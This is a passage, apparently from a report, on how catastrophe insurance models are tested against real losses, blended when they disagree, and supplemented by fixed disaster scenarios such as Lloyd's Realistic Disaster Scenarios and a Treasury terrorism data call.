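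The models perform best on storms that do most of their damage by wind. The reinsurance broker JLT Re compared modelled and actual losses for large American hurricanes from 2004 to 2017 and found that the models had done fairly well on hurricanes with moderate losses, wherever they landed, according to Artemis' *Risk models challenged in estimating complex hurricanes losses*. For Katrina, Ike in 2008 and Sandy in 2012, losses that the models left out made up a large part of the total, perhaps most of it. Fulcher and colleagues also write that the firms quickly and accurately estimated the industry's total losses from the three European windstorms of December 1999, although losses at individual insurers were again harder to estimate.

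Guy Carpenter finds that AIR and RMS have underestimated American hurricane losses more often than overestimated them. Leaving out a source of loss can only make an estimate too low. Modellers add to their models whenever a disaster exposes an omission, as they did with storm surge after Katrina. In 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded towns in the mountains of North Carolina, and a broker quoted by Naik complained that the models had concentrated on the coast.

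Verisk calculates that its models covered the perils and regions responsible for 94% of insured catastrophe losses from 2016 to 2025. Verisk counts a loss as covered if it had a model for that peril and region, whether or not the model's estimate was accurate.

A broader test compares modelled average losses with actual losses over several years. Verisk's *Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2023) lists the worldwide average annual loss that the firm has calculated each year since 2012. These figures average $75 billion for 2013 to 2017, when actual losses averaged about $70 billion. For 2018 to 2022, both averages are $101 billion. The agreement is close, but yearly losses vary so much that even a ten-year average can easily differ from the true mean by 15%. The comparison would therefore reveal an error of a factor of two, but probably not an error of 20%.

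Verisk's newest model differs more from recent experience. It puts the average annual loss for 2026 at $171 billion, while actual losses over the past ten years averaged $134 billion after adjustment for inflation and growth in property. Verisk attributes the low recent total to luck, and it sets storm activity in the model above the historical average because the seas are warmer. Catastrophe losses are also skewed, so losses in most decades are somewhat below the long-run average. But a model that overestimated the risk by about 28% would produce the same gap.

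### Why frequency is nearly untestable

Insurers rely heavily on the loss with a return period of 100 years, which is one of the hardest model results to check. Suppose a model gives some loss a 1-in-100 chance each year, and no such loss has occurred in the 34 years since Andrew. The chance of going that long without one is 71% (0.99 to the power of 34) if the model is right, and 50% if the true return period is only 50 years. The evidence favours the model by just 1.4 to 1, so someone who thought the two figures equally likely in 1992 should now be 59% confident in the model. One such loss in 34 years would have favoured the 50-year figure, also by 1.4 to 1. With no losses, it would take about 295 years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the model's favour.

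An actuary can test an estimate of average claims within five or ten years, but Fulcher and colleagues consider this impossible for a 1-in-100-year loss. Both the model and the coast it described would also have changed long before the test was over.

A loss that the model treats as almost impossible is much more informative. WTW's *Rethinking catastrophe model evaluation by getting out of Model Land* (2024) considers an insurer that suffers a very rare loss the year after modelling it, and must decide whether it was unlucky or had the wrong model. Suppose the insurer was 95% confident in a model that gave the loss a return period of 1,000 years, and 5% confident in a rival that gave it a return period of 50. The loss is 20 times more likely under the rival, so the insurer's confidence in the rival should rise to 51%. If the insurer had been completely certain of its original model, the loss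 would not have changed its view.

After Hurricane Katrina, analysts pointed out that most models had treated such a storm as a $10 billion event at most, according to Claims Journal's *Lloyd’s Comments on Cat Models* (2006). Clark acknowledged in ProgramBusiness' *Katrina drove criticism, change and innovation in cat models* that modelled losses for the Gulf region had been too low. Such evidence should be interpreted with some caution, though, because people notice the disasters that happen. An insurer that covers 100 unrelated regions and hazards should expect one 1-in-100-year loss in an average year.

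A better test would check many return periods at once. Twenty unrelated combinations of region and hazard would provide 680 years of evidence in 34 years. About seven of the model's 1-in-100-year losses should have occurred in that time if the model were correct, and about 14 if the true return periods were all 50 years. A rule of rejecting the model after ten or more such losses would reject a correct model about 15% of the time and accept one with true return periods of 50 years about 13% of the time. The test would show whether a firm's return periods were too long in general, but not which ones. It would also require insurers to keep each year's model results instead of recalculating the past with the latest version.

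Modellers can also test the frequency of the hazard instead of the loss. A weather station may have decades of wind records, so Guy Carpenter compares the return periods of wind speeds in a model with the records at places such as Heathrow airport. This test uses every windy day as evidence, including days without damage. Modellers must still extrapolate to the most violent winds, and the test gives no information about levees or supply chains.

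### Judging models against past storms

In 1999 *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*, by Pielke, Landsea and colleagues, including an insurance actuary, proposed a public benchmark for catastrophe models. The paper begins with a forecaster of the 1880s who predicted each day whether there would be a tornado. He was right 96.6% of the time, but predicting "no tornado" every day would have been right 98.2% of the time. Weather forecasters therefore credit a forecast with skill only if it is more accurate than one based on the historical average, and Pielke and colleagues wanted to judge catastrophe models the same way.

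The historical average has to reflect today's property, so they rescale each past loss by three factors:

rescaled loss = original loss × inflation × growth in wealth per person × growth in local population

The New England hurricane of 1938 caused $306 million of damage. By 1995, prices were 11.75 times as high, real wealth per person was 2.224 times as high, and the affected coastal counties had 2.08 times as many people. Multiplying the original damage by these three factors gives about $16.6 billion. By the same method, the hurricane that hit Miami in 1926 would have caused over $80 billion of damage in 1998, almost three times as much as Andrew.

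Suppose the benchmark, based on rescaled losses from similar storms, is that a new hurricane will cost an insurer $100 million, and the actual loss is $150 million. A model that predicted $175 million has skill, because its error is half that of the benchmark. A model that predicted $200 million was no better than the benchmark, and one that predicted $50 million was worse. An insurer could make the same comparison with whole exceedance curves.

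Pielke and colleagues used the method to test AIR's model. AIR supplied its estimates of what past hurricanes would have cost insurers in 1998. For the storms of 1952 to 1995, these came to 56% of the rescaled total damage. Insurers had paid about 50% of the total damage in recent hurricanes, so AIR's estimates were about 12% higher than that share would imply. Pielke and colleagues considered the model reasonable in aggregate.

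This test covered the losses from known storms but not the frequency of storms that had never happened. The rescaling also omits changes in building codes and insurance terms, although Pielke and colleagues added a factor for the number of homes per person. The benchmark isn't independent of the models, since modellers calibrate them to many of the same storms. It works best as a check on average losses. A firm whose modelled average is far above the rescaled average should be able to explain the difference, as Verisk tries to do by citing warmer seas.

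Pielke and colleagues also wanted insurers to agree on the adjustments and pool their claims and model results in a central archive. Pielke suspected that some users had little interest in the outcome. In an essay from the same year, reprinted in *Catastrophe Models* (Pielke 2005), he argued that banks could create and trade catastrophe bonds as long as some model put a number on the risk, and that other people would bear the loss if the number was wrong.

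### Whether the models kept insurers solvent

Modelling firms also cite insurers' survival of later disasters as evidence for the models. Milliman's *Taking catastrophe models out of the black box* contrasts 11 insolvencies after Andrew with none after Katrina, a much larger loss. In Insurance & Technology's *Catastrophe Modelers Credit Hurricane Andrew with Jump-Starting Business*, Jayanta Guin of AIR credited the models with helping insurers survive Katrina and the Tohoku earthquake.

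The count of insurer failures is too favourable to the models. Three Florida insurers owned by the Poe Financial Group failed in 2006 after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. Katrina also did most of its damage outside Florida, and small local companies in Florida had accounted for most of the failures after Andrew.

Insurers also had more capital by then. American property and casualty insurers held about $390 billion at the end of 2004, so Katrina's insured loss equalled 10% to 12% of their capital, about the same share as Andrew's. Reinsurers absorbed a large part of the losses, and Cleary reports that those in Bermuda lost a quarter of their capital in 2005. Investors soon replaced that capital, as they had after Andrew. The federal flood insurance programme paid about $16 billion for Katrina's flood damage, which private home insurers mostly excluded. Florida had set up its own hurricane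 reinsurance fund after Andrew.

The models helped raise this money. Reinsurers used them to decide how much cover they could safely sell, and investors might not have put billions of dollars into new Bermuda companies without some estimate of the risk. But Katrina's losses exceeded most model estimates, so the insurers that survived it relied on more capital and reinsurance than their models indicated they would need for that storm.

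Florida's insurers had far better models in 2021 than in 1992, but six that sold home insurance in the state became insolvent in 2022, the last of them the day before Hurricane Ian arrived. No major hurricane had struck Florida since Michael in 2018. The companies had paid for years of lawsuits and disputed roof claims, some arising from Hurricane Irma in 2017, while the price of reinsurance rose. Hurricane models could not have predicted most of these costs. United Property & Casualty, one of the insurers that had told regulators they gave their models "100 percent credibility", was already withdrawing from the market when Ian struck, and it failed five months later.

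## Combining models that disagree

Later disasters seldom show which of two catastrophe models is better, so an insurer that has several must decide what to do when their results differ. Heitfield, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, found large differences among the seven hurricane models that Florida had approved for use in 2021. Across ZIP codes, the standard deviation of the seven expected yearly losses averaged 31% of their mean and ranged from 15% to 62%. For a house insured for $300,000 in an average ZIP code, the mean of the seven estimates would be about $1,275 a year and the standard deviation about $400. The models mostly agreed on which ZIP codes were dangerous, but the lowest estimates for the riskiest quarter of ZIP codes were similar to the average estimates for the next riskiest quarter.

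### Where the models differ

All seven firms start from the same government record of storms, so Heitfield concludes that the spread comes mainly from their methods and judgements. Some give less weight to older storms, for example, and they rely to different degrees on claims, engineering and opinion to estimate damage. He bases this on the firms' filings and doesn't measure how much each judgement contributes. Some of the spread may also come from private data. Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011) points out that the firms have different sources of information on damage.

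Older filings help show where the models disagree. *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014), a presentation for the Casualty Actuarial Society, gives two average annual losses from each of four models for the same Florida homes. One uses only the storms on record, and the other uses the modelling firm's full event set.

| Model | Storms on record | Full event set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS (version 11) | $2.67bn | $3.47bn | 1.30 |
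| AIR | $2.84bn | $3.62bn | 1.27 |
| EQE | $3.26bn | $3.99bn | 1.22 |
| ARA | $4.13bn | $5.28bn | 1.28 |

ARA's figure is 55% higher than RMS's for the recorded storms and 52% higher for the full event set. The firms therefore disagreed mostly about the winds and damage a given storm would cause, and much less about how many storms to expect, at least for the state as a whole.

The models' central estimates of Florida's 1-in-100-year residential loss ranged from $47.5 billion to $62.1 billion. The 95% ranges around these estimates differed far more. The narrowest ran from $48.4 billion to $52.7 billion, while another extended up to $145.7 billion. The narrowest range can hardly include uncertainty about how often hurricanes strike Florida, since a rate based on 75 landfalls has a standard error of about 12%.

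Pielke (2012), in *Cat Model Mayhem*, cites his student Jessica Weinkle's finding that five models put the cost of a Category 5 storm in Florida between $18 billion and $146 billion. Those figures match the lowest and highest ends of the 95% ranges for the 100-year loss, so the spread probably runs from one firm's low case to another's high case, which exaggerates the disagreement.

### Choosing, averaging or adjusting

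Many insurers use one model because they can't afford more than one licence, according to Reinsurance News. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Calder, Couper and Lo, 2013) recommends using a single model when it is clearly the best. Latchman (2014) of AIR points out that averaging a good model with a poor one would make the result worse. But an insurer with one model is exposed to all of that model's errors, and an insurer that is free to choose can pick the model whose results suit it best.

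Averaging models allows some of their errors to cancel. RMS's *A Weight on Your Mind* (2013) compares the practice to climate science, where researchers routinely combine models. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) reports that Florida's hurricane reinsurance fund sets its rates from a weighted average of five models. The weights are hard to justify. Guy Carpenter, which recommends using several models, admitted in 2011 that nobody had settled how best to set the weights.

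An insurer can also weight models by peril or region, for example by using one firm's model for hurricanes and another's for earthquakes. This lets it use each model where it is strongest, and it works well if the disasters are independent. Varying the weights within a single hurricane region causes problems because one storm can hit several states. If an insurer gives a model 70% of the weight in Florida and 30% in Georgia, some simulated storms that cross both states will be counted only in Florida. Mao (2015), in *Catastrophe Model Blending*, warns that the insurer then can't add up the losses from one storm correctly.

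Other insurers adjust one model to fit their own opinion of the risk, called a house view. The CAS presentation gives the example of an insurer that likes a model but thinks its near-term hurricane rates are too high. The model's long-term version has 1.76 storms a year and its near-term version has 2.20, which is 25% more, but the insurer expects only 13% more. The insurer can move each event's rate 52% of the way (13 ÷ 25) from the long-term value to the near-term one. This preserves the model's estimate of which coasts will get the extra storms, whereas multiplying every long-term rate by 1.13 would not. An insurer can also adjust modelled damage to match its own claims, although Mao cautions that past claims contain too little information about the most extreme losses.

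A logic tree combines assumptions instead of finished models. Each uncertain assumption becomes a fork, the modeller gives each branch a weight, and every path through the forks is a complete model. Suppose a modeller gives 60% weight to a rate of 0.66 major landfalls a year and 40% to a rate of 0.9. The modeller also gives 70% weight to the standard vulnerability functions and 30% to functions with 50% higher damage.

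| Landfall rate | Damage | Weight | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | standard | 42% | $1.00bn |
| 0.66 | 50% higher | 18% | $1.50bn |
| 0.90 | standard | 28% | $1.36bn |
| 0.90 | 50% higher | 12% | $2.05bn |

The weighted average is $1.32 billion. The tree also shows which assumption matters more, since the higher damage adds 50% to the loss and the higher landfall rate adds 36%. Earthquake modellers have long used logic trees, but insurers can rarely build one from commercial models, because licences usually prevent them from separating the components.

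### Averaging losses or averaging probabilities

Suppose one model estimates the 1-in-100-year loss at $20 billion and another at $100 billion, and an insurer has equal confidence in both. In each model, the probability of exceeding a given loss falls with the square of that loss, so doubling the loss quarters the probability. The probability of a loss above x billion dollars is then 1% × (20/x)² in the optimistic model and 1% × (100/x)² in the pessimistic one.

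The insurer can average the two models' 100-year losses, which gives $60 billion. Actuaries call this severity blending. It can instead average the two models' probabilities of exceeding each loss, which is called frequency blending. The average probability of a loss above $x billion is 1% × (20² + 100²)/2x², or 1% × 5,200/x². It equals 1% when x is the square root of 5,200, so the 100-year loss is about $72 billion.

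| Loss | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| $60bn | 0.11% | 2.78% | 1.44% |
| $72bn | 0.08% | 1.93% | 1.00% |
| $100bn | 0.04% | 1% | 0.52% |

Averaging the probabilities reflects uncertainty about which model is right. If each model has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of a loss above $60 billion is half of 0.11% plus half of 2.78%, or 1.44%. An insurer that held $60 billion to survive all but one year in 100 would actually be covered for all but one year in 69. Calder and colleagues explain that averaging losses is instead meant to find a middle figure that won't be too badly wrong whichever model is right.

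The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging losses also affects reinsurance prices. The expected loss on a layer is the area under the exceedance curve between the layer's limits, if one ignores years with more than one disaster. For a layer from $100 billion to $150 billion, this is $13 million a year in the optimistic model and $333 million in the pessimistic one, an average of $173 million. The curve of averaged probabilities also gives $173 million, but the curve of averaged losses gives $120 million.

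Averaging probabilities sometimes produces the smaller loss. If the pessimistic curve were flatter, with a 1.5% chance of a loss above $60 billion instead of 2.78%, the average probability would be 0.8% and the 100-year loss would be less than $60 billion. Dietz and Niehörster found this pattern in their 15 Florida curves. The two methods give nearly the same answer when the models are fairly close. In one CAS example, models with 100-year losses of $12.5 million and $7.8 million give about $10 million by either method. At 10,000 years, the models are further apart, at $94 million and $254 million, and averaging probabilities gives $192 million, 10% more than averaging losses.

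In practice, insurers average probabilities by mixing simulated years. RMS's *Will it Blend?* (2013) describes a 70/30 blend of two year-loss tables, each with 10,000 years, made by drawing 7,000 years at random from one and 3,000 from the other. Each year keeps its own storms, so the insurer can still apply its reinsurance contracts to them. An average of two losses corresponds to no particular storm, but Homer and Li note that managers and regulators usually see averaged losses, so one company can end up with two different "blended" results.

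### What a single curve hides

Either method produces one curve. In the example, the averaged curve shows a 1% chance of a loss above $72 billion, but not that the insurer thinks the true figure is either 0.08% or 1.9%. That uncertainty raises the chance of repeated large losses. If the probability were known to be 1%, the chance of at least two years with losses that large in ten would be 0.43%. With the two models equally likely to be right, it is 0.75%.

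After a loss above $72 billion, the insurer should be 96% confident in the pessimistic model. That would raise its estimate of the 100-year loss to about $98 billion, so it would need much more capital just after losing a great deal of it.

The alternative is to show every model's curve, or a band around the central one. The broker Guy Carpenter considers a band more realistic, though much less precise. Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011) reports the broker's estimates that the band runs from 60% to 190% of the modelled loss for a national portfolio, and from 25% to 430% for a local one. A local insurer with a modelled loss of $100 million should therefore treat any loss from $25 million to $430 million as plausible. With a band, the insurer can see that deciding how much reinsurance to buy is still a matter of judgement.

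Guy Carpenter also shows a narrower band after combining two models, because independent errors partly cancel. The errors of catastrophe models are not independent, however, and the formula for the variance of pooled insurance policies applies to pooled models too. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, averaging seven models would reduce the typical error by 24%, compared with 62% if the errors were independent. Averaging two independent models would reduce the error more than averaging these seven, and adding more correlated models would never change that.

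The true correlation is unknown, but there are good reasons to think it is substantial. The models share a storm record, and Guy Carpenter concedes that using several of them cannot overcome the limits of historical data, which it calls the main source of uncertainty. The firms have also shared people. Karen Clark founded two of the firms with models approved in Florida, AIR (now Verisk) and Karen Clark & Co. Models can also share omissions. Averaging the Japanese earthquake models of early 2011 would not have accounted for a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku.

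If every insurer averages the same models with the same weights, they will all make the same mistakes. Artemis reports research suggesting that the industry is safer when more approved models are in use.

### RMS's 2011 hurricane revision

In February 2011 RMS released version 11 of its American hurricane model. A month earlier, Guy Carpenter's *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011) had called it the largest version change in RMS's history. According to the report, several reinsurers were already adjusting their prices for it, although no insurer, broker or reinsurer had a copy. Insurers' modelled losses rose by 20% to 100%, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011). Nakada (2011), in *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS*, puts the increase in the industry's 100-year loss at around 50% and writes that the expected losses of catastrophe bonds doubled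 on average.

No hurricane had struck the United States since 2008, so the increase came from RMS's reinterpretation of earlier storms and claims. RMS told a Louisiana insurance commission that it had updated all four components of the model for the first time since 2003, according to the commission's minutes (LPCIC 2011). The model's estimate of average annual wind losses in Louisiana rose by 50%, mainly because RMS had changed its method for calculating how hurricanes weaken over land.

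The revised RMS hurricane model raised expected losses in Florida by only 6.5% and lowered the estimated risk in some coastal areas, such as Miami-Dade, but it raised the exposure of many insurers that specialised in inland homes by 50% to 70%, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Approves Use of Revised RMS Hurricane Model* (2011).

Ming Lee, the chief executive of AIR, told Insurance Journal that his firm's view of the risk had not changed and that clients should treat a dramatic revision as a red flag. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also said that AIR had included inland losses for many years. If so, an RMS client that had run both models before 2011 might have noticed the difference. An increase of 50% was well within Guy Carpenter's range for a national portfolio, so an insurer that took the range seriously should not have been shocked.

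An insurer that averaged losses from RMS and one other model equally would have seen only about half of the increase, if the other model had not changed and the two had started from similar figures. Insurers value this stability, and some relied on RMS so heavily that they could not easily switch, as Guy Carpenter (2012) reported. But a smoother estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, and Mao warns that blending can create a "false sense of security". If the RMS revision was correct, averaging would have delayed a necessary increase.

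### The price of disagreement

Averaging probabilities can also produce a surprisingly low premium. In Dietz and Niehörster's Florida calculation, the 15 versions of the model gave premiums between $8.8 billion and $16.3 billion, and averaging their probabilities gave a lower premium than 12 of them. It was about 13% below the $11.3 billion premium that Dietz and Niehörster calculated by giving the highest and lowest estimates equal weight. Averaging losses gave a premium about 7% below the $11.3 billion.

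Averaging probabilities weights each model only by how likely it is to be right, so an insurer that wants to be especially cautious about the most pessimistic model has to allow for that separately. Dietz and Niehörster priced cover for 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica using six vulnerability functions. Averaging probabilities would produce as high a premium as their equal-weight rule only if the insurer gave the most pessimistic function 69% of the weight.

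Their rule has its own weakness, because the capital charge depends only on the most extreme models. Removing the most pessimistic Florida model cuts the $11.3 billion premium to $10.1 billion, while removing most of the others hardly changes it. An insurer using the rule therefore has to decide carefully whether an extreme model is credible enough to include.

Homeowners also appear to pay higher premiums where models disagree more. Heitfield compared the spread of the seven models' estimates with average premiums in 2019 and 2021 in 560 Florida ZIP codes, home to 76% of the state's population. He adjusted for expected losses, house prices, incomes and population density. Because premiums in some ZIP codes might be high for reasons he could not observe, he also examined how they changed within each ZIP code. Some firms made major updates to their models between the two years, which changed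 how much the models disagreed in each place.

He estimates that if the spread in 2021 had been 10% smaller, a typical homeowner would have saved $50 to $90 a year, or about 1.5% to 2.7% of the premium. The higher figure uses differences between ZIP codes as well as changes within them. The lower figure uses only changes within ZIP codes, which removes the effect of anything permanent about a ZIP code but not of other changes between 2019 and 2021. For example, if lawsuit costs rose fastest where the spread grew, that could produce the same pattern.

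Heitfield offers two main explanations. Insurers may dislike ambiguity and charge more when they are unsure of the risk, as surveys of actuaries and underwriters suggest. They may also take advantage of rate regulation. Florida's regulator must approve their rates, and an insurer can support its request with whichever approved model gives the higher losses.

Suppose the models' average estimate of annual losses for a house stays at $1,000, but the highest estimate rises from $1,300 to $1,500. An insurer averse to ambiguity would raise its price because it fears that $1,500 is right. Another insurer might be confident in $1,000 but submit the $1,500 estimate to the regulator so that it can charge more. The premium rises in both cases, and Heitfield's data can't be used to tell them apart because they include premiums but not insurers' beliefs or the models they submitted.

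He suggests comparing states with strict and loose rate regulation, since insurers have no reason to choose a model to persuade the regulator where the regulator doesn't limit their prices. If insurers are averse to ambiguity, better models would be the main way to lower premiums. If they are instead choosing models to justify higher rates, regulators could require them to use an average of the approved models.

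## Using fixed disaster scenarios alongside probabilities

An insurer that averages seven catastrophe models still has no estimate for a disaster that all seven omit. One remedy is a deterministic scenario, in which each insurer calculates its own loss from a specified event without needing the event's probability. The scenario's author specifies what happens, where, and how much damage results. Each insurer then applies the terms of the policies it has sold in the affected area, as in the last step of a catastrophe model.

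A scenario gives the loss from one particular disaster, whereas an exceedance curve combines the chances of losses from every cause. Supervisors can add up different insurers' losses from a scenario because the same event causes them all, but they can't add up losses read off the insurers' curves. If one insurer's 1-in-100-year loss is $1 billion from a Florida hurricane and another's is $1 billion from a Californian earthquake, their combined 1-in-100-year loss is usually well below $2 billion.

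### Lloyd's Realistic Disaster Scenarios

Lloyd's of London is a market where businesses called syndicates sell insurance, each backed by its own capital. A single disaster can cause losses for many of them. Lloyd's has studied such disasters for decades, and 57 underwriting firms took part in its exercises in 2023, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026). Lloyd's explains in *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* that the market has to be able to withstand several catastrophes in one year.

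Every syndicate must estimate its losses for a fixed set of events, including hurricanes in Florida and the Gulf of Mexico, two consecutive storms on the Atlantic seaboard, earthquakes in California and Japan, a British flood, terrorist attacks and cyber attacks. Specialist scenarios, such as an aircraft collision or the loss of satellites, matter to fewer syndicates, and each reports them only if its losses would exceed a threshold. Each syndicate must also devise two scenarios of its own to cover its largest remaining accumulations. An accumulation is the total an insurer could lose from one event that strikes many of its policies.

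Syndicates report their scenario losses twice a year and also forecast them in their business plans. Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026) limits a syndicate's loss from any one scenario, before reinsurance, to 80% of the sum of its required capital and expected profit. After reinsurance, the limit is 30% of that sum. Suppose a syndicate has £200 million of required capital and expects a profit of £20 million. Its limits are £176 million before reinsurance and £66 million after it. If a Florida hurricane would cost the syndicate £150 million, of which reinsurers would pay £70 million, the remaining £80 million exceeds the limit by £14 million. The syndicate must then buy more reinsurance or sell less cover in Florida, regardless of the hurricane's estimated probability.

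### The Treasury's attack on Virginia

The US Treasury runs a larger exercise for the federal programme that shares insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks. Each year it collects data from the insurers in the programme. According to Carpenter and colleagues, reporting has been mandatory since 2017, except for insurers that earn less than $10 million in premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance. Every year from 2017 to 2026, the Treasury has included questions about a hypothetical attack, which small insurers do not have to answer.

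The scenario in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* takes place at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 10 June 2025. Terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. The explosion hits 11 data centres and an electricity substation. It destroys all property within 100 metres, half between 100 and 300 metres, and a quarter between 300 and 500 metres. Fires add to the damage. Insurers must assume that 40% of the workers they cover in this zone die, and the Treasury gives percentages for three grades of injury.

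At the same moment, the terrorists use malware to disable a large cloud provider throughout the United States. Its services return in four equal parts, after 18, 36, 72 and 168 hours. Suppose a retailer loses $10,000 of profit for every hour without the cloud, and its policy covers losses after the first 12 hours. The insurer pays for 6, 24, 60 or 156 hours, depending on when the retailer's service returns. If each is equally likely, the average payment is $615,000.

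The Treasury also settles the legal questions in the scenario by requiring insurers to assume that the government certifies the event as terrorism and that exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure do not apply. After Hurricane Katrina, insurers could not be sure whether their flood exclusions would apply.

Insurers report their total loss and how much of it they, their reinsurers and the government would each pay. Reported losses in the Ashburn scenario total about $14.6 billion, of which the government would initially pay $4.8 billion. Cyber policies account for about $12.9 billion, eight times as much as property damage and injuries to workers. Captives, insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks, would lose $4.7 billion, of which only $38 million would come from property damage and injuries. An insurer that looked only at the buildings it covered in Ashburn would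 therefore miss most of its potential loss.

However, the total for cyber policies does not describe a single attack, because the Treasury told each insurer to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it most. Suppose one insurer would lose $100 million if provider X failed and $40 million if provider Y failed, while another would lose $30 million and $90 million. Together they would report $190 million, but either failure would cost them only $130 million. The instruction shows each insurer's worst case but exaggerates the combined loss.

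Other choices make the total too low. It omits small insurers, and it omits legal liability, which accounted for an estimated 12% of insured losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Moving a storm along the coast

Karen Clark's firm combines a fixed event with a stated probability. In *A Role for Characteristic Event Methodology in Catastrophe Risk Management* (Insurance Journal, 2012), she describes a characteristic event as a storm or other disaster whose physical strength has a chosen return period in a given region, such as 100, 250 or 500 years. The modeller moves the storm along the coast without changing its wind field and calculates the loss at each landfall point.

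For Texas, the 100-year storm resembles the one that destroyed Galveston in 1900, with winds of up to 167 mph on land, according to Karen Clark & Company (2013). Clark writes in PropertyCasualty360 (2016) that this storm would cause fairly little insured damage along most of the coast, but would cost insurers more than $50 billion near Galveston or Houston and more than $150 billion at the worst landfall points. Conventional models put the 1-in-100-year loss for Texas at about $40 billion. In the north-east, the firm moved its storm in 10-mile steps between western Long Island and Nantucket, using 22 landfall points. Insurance Journal (2013) reports losses of over $100 billion at the western end.

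For example, two insurers might cover houses on a coast with ten equally likely landfall points. The only storm that can damage the houses has a 1% chance of striking the coast each year, so each point has a 0.1% chance. Insurer A has spread its policies evenly, while Insurer B has sold many of its policies in a city at one of these points.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the storm lands at the city | $100m | $500m |
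| Loss at any of the other nine points | $100m | $100m |
| Average annual loss | $1.0m | $1.4m |
| 1-in-100-year loss | $100m | $100m |
| 1-in-1,000-year loss | $100m | $500m |

Both insurers have a 1% yearly chance of losing at least $100 million, so they have the same 1-in-100-year loss. If each holds $150 million to pay claims, both seem safe by that measure, but a storm that hit the city would ruin insurer B.

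Canadian Underwriter (2014) reports that Clark's firm found a big difference between these two measures in dozens of real portfolios. The firm sells the method, and the comparison can also mislead. The 100-year storm strikes somewhere in the region once a century on average, but it strikes the worst point much less often. With 22 equally likely points, it would hit any particular one about once in 2,200 years. The $150 billion loss in Texas therefore does not prove the conventional $40 billion estimate wrong, because that estimate reflects how seldom a storm hits Houston.

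Insurer B could also find its problem with a conventional catastrophe model, by checking the 1-in-1,000-year loss or by sorting the simulated storms in the event table by size of loss. But many managers look only at the 1-in-100-year figure. A real event set may have few storms of the right strength near any one town, so an insurer could have a dangerous concentration in a gap between simulated tracks. Moving one storm in regular steps avoids most such gaps.

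### Learning from near misses

Gordon Woo, a mathematician at RMS, asks how past disasters could have been worse. Psychologists call such thoughts downward counterfactuals. The analyst changes something that could easily have been different, such as a storm's track or the hour of an earthquake, and recalculates the loss. Events that did little harm can be as useful as famous disasters, and they add a good deal to the record in a field with few losses.

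Hurricane Hugo would have been a good subject for a fixed scenario in 1989. According to PropertyCasualty360, its strongest winds missed Charleston and came ashore to the north, in a thinly populated area. The industry could have asked what the same winds would have done to Charleston or Miami, instead of treating Hugo's loss as a guide to the worst case. Clark estimates that Andrew could have cost $60 billion if it had landed further north, closer to downtown Miami.

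To estimate loss frequencies from near misses, an analyst also has to estimate how likely each alternative was. Suppose that, a day before landfall, Andrew had a 10% chance of taking the $60 billion track and a 90% chance of causing the $15.5 billion loss that occurred. The average loss would be about $20 billion, 29% more than the actual loss. But Andrew might also have come ashore in the Everglades and caused only $2 billion of damage. If that had a 30% chance, and the $60 billion track still had a 10% chance, the actual loss would have a 60% chance and the average would fall to $15.9 billion. An analyst who considers only the worse outcomes will find useful scenarios but overestimate the risk.

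Large sets of simulated tracks, like those for Hurricane Dora, include outcomes both better and worse than what actually happened. Analysts have no equivalent of a weather model for a foiled terrorist plot or a cyber attack that failed by luck, so they have to rely on judgement.

### Objections to scenarios

One objection is that whoever writes a scenario can make it survivable. A syndicate that must invent two disasters has a reason to pick mild ones, particularly if the results could restrict its business. Lloyd's reduces this temptation by exempting the two invented scenarios from its loss limits, unless the syndicate relies on Lloyd's standard capital model. For 2027, it also requires syndicates to describe the scenarios they choose. The Treasury writes its own scenario and makes insurers assume the worst-case cloud provider, while Clark's method tests every landfall point. A supervisor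 could still choose a mild scenario to avoid alarming the public, so it helps if supervisors publish the details, as the Treasury does.

Insurers may also manage their business to fit the listed events. If the official storm always lands at the same place, an insurer can meet its limit by selling policies 50 miles away. In the example above, insurer B would pass any test that put the storm at one of the nine points outside the city. Supervisors can respond by changing the scenario, but then they cannot compare results across years. The Treasury's 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, produced losses of about $1.5 billion. The Ashburn total was nearly ten times higher because the Treasury had designed a different attack, not because insurers had taken on ten times the risk.

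Lloyd's keeps most of its scenarios and replaces them when they become outdated. It began developing four new cyber scenarios in late 2025 after market participants questioned the relevance of the old ones, according to Lloyd's *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*. During 2026 syndicates must report losses for both sets so that the results can be compared. A scenario can also be kept secret beforehand. In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, ran a live exercise and revealed its scenario in stages over three weeks. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) describes the exercise as a "fire drill" rather than a test of models.

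The most serious limitation of fixed scenarios is that an insurer can't calculate a premium from the size of a loss without estimating how often it will occur. A $500 million scenario contributes $500,000 to the average annual loss if its yearly probability is 0.1% and $5 million if it is 1%. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, for AI risks, one group should write scenarios and a separate group of underwriters should estimate their probabilities and losses. This would turn the scenarios into an event set, but the probabilities would have the same weaknesses as other expert estimates.

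An insurer can sometimes make a decision without a precise probability. Suppose insurer B collects $2 million a year for covering the city against the storm. It loses money on average if the yearly probability of the $500 million loss is above 0.4%. Underwriters who can't say whether the probability is 0.05% or 0.2% can still agree that the premium covers the expected loss. If their estimates run from 0.1% to 2%, they have no sound basis for the price and should limit how much cover they sell.

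### Which tool to use

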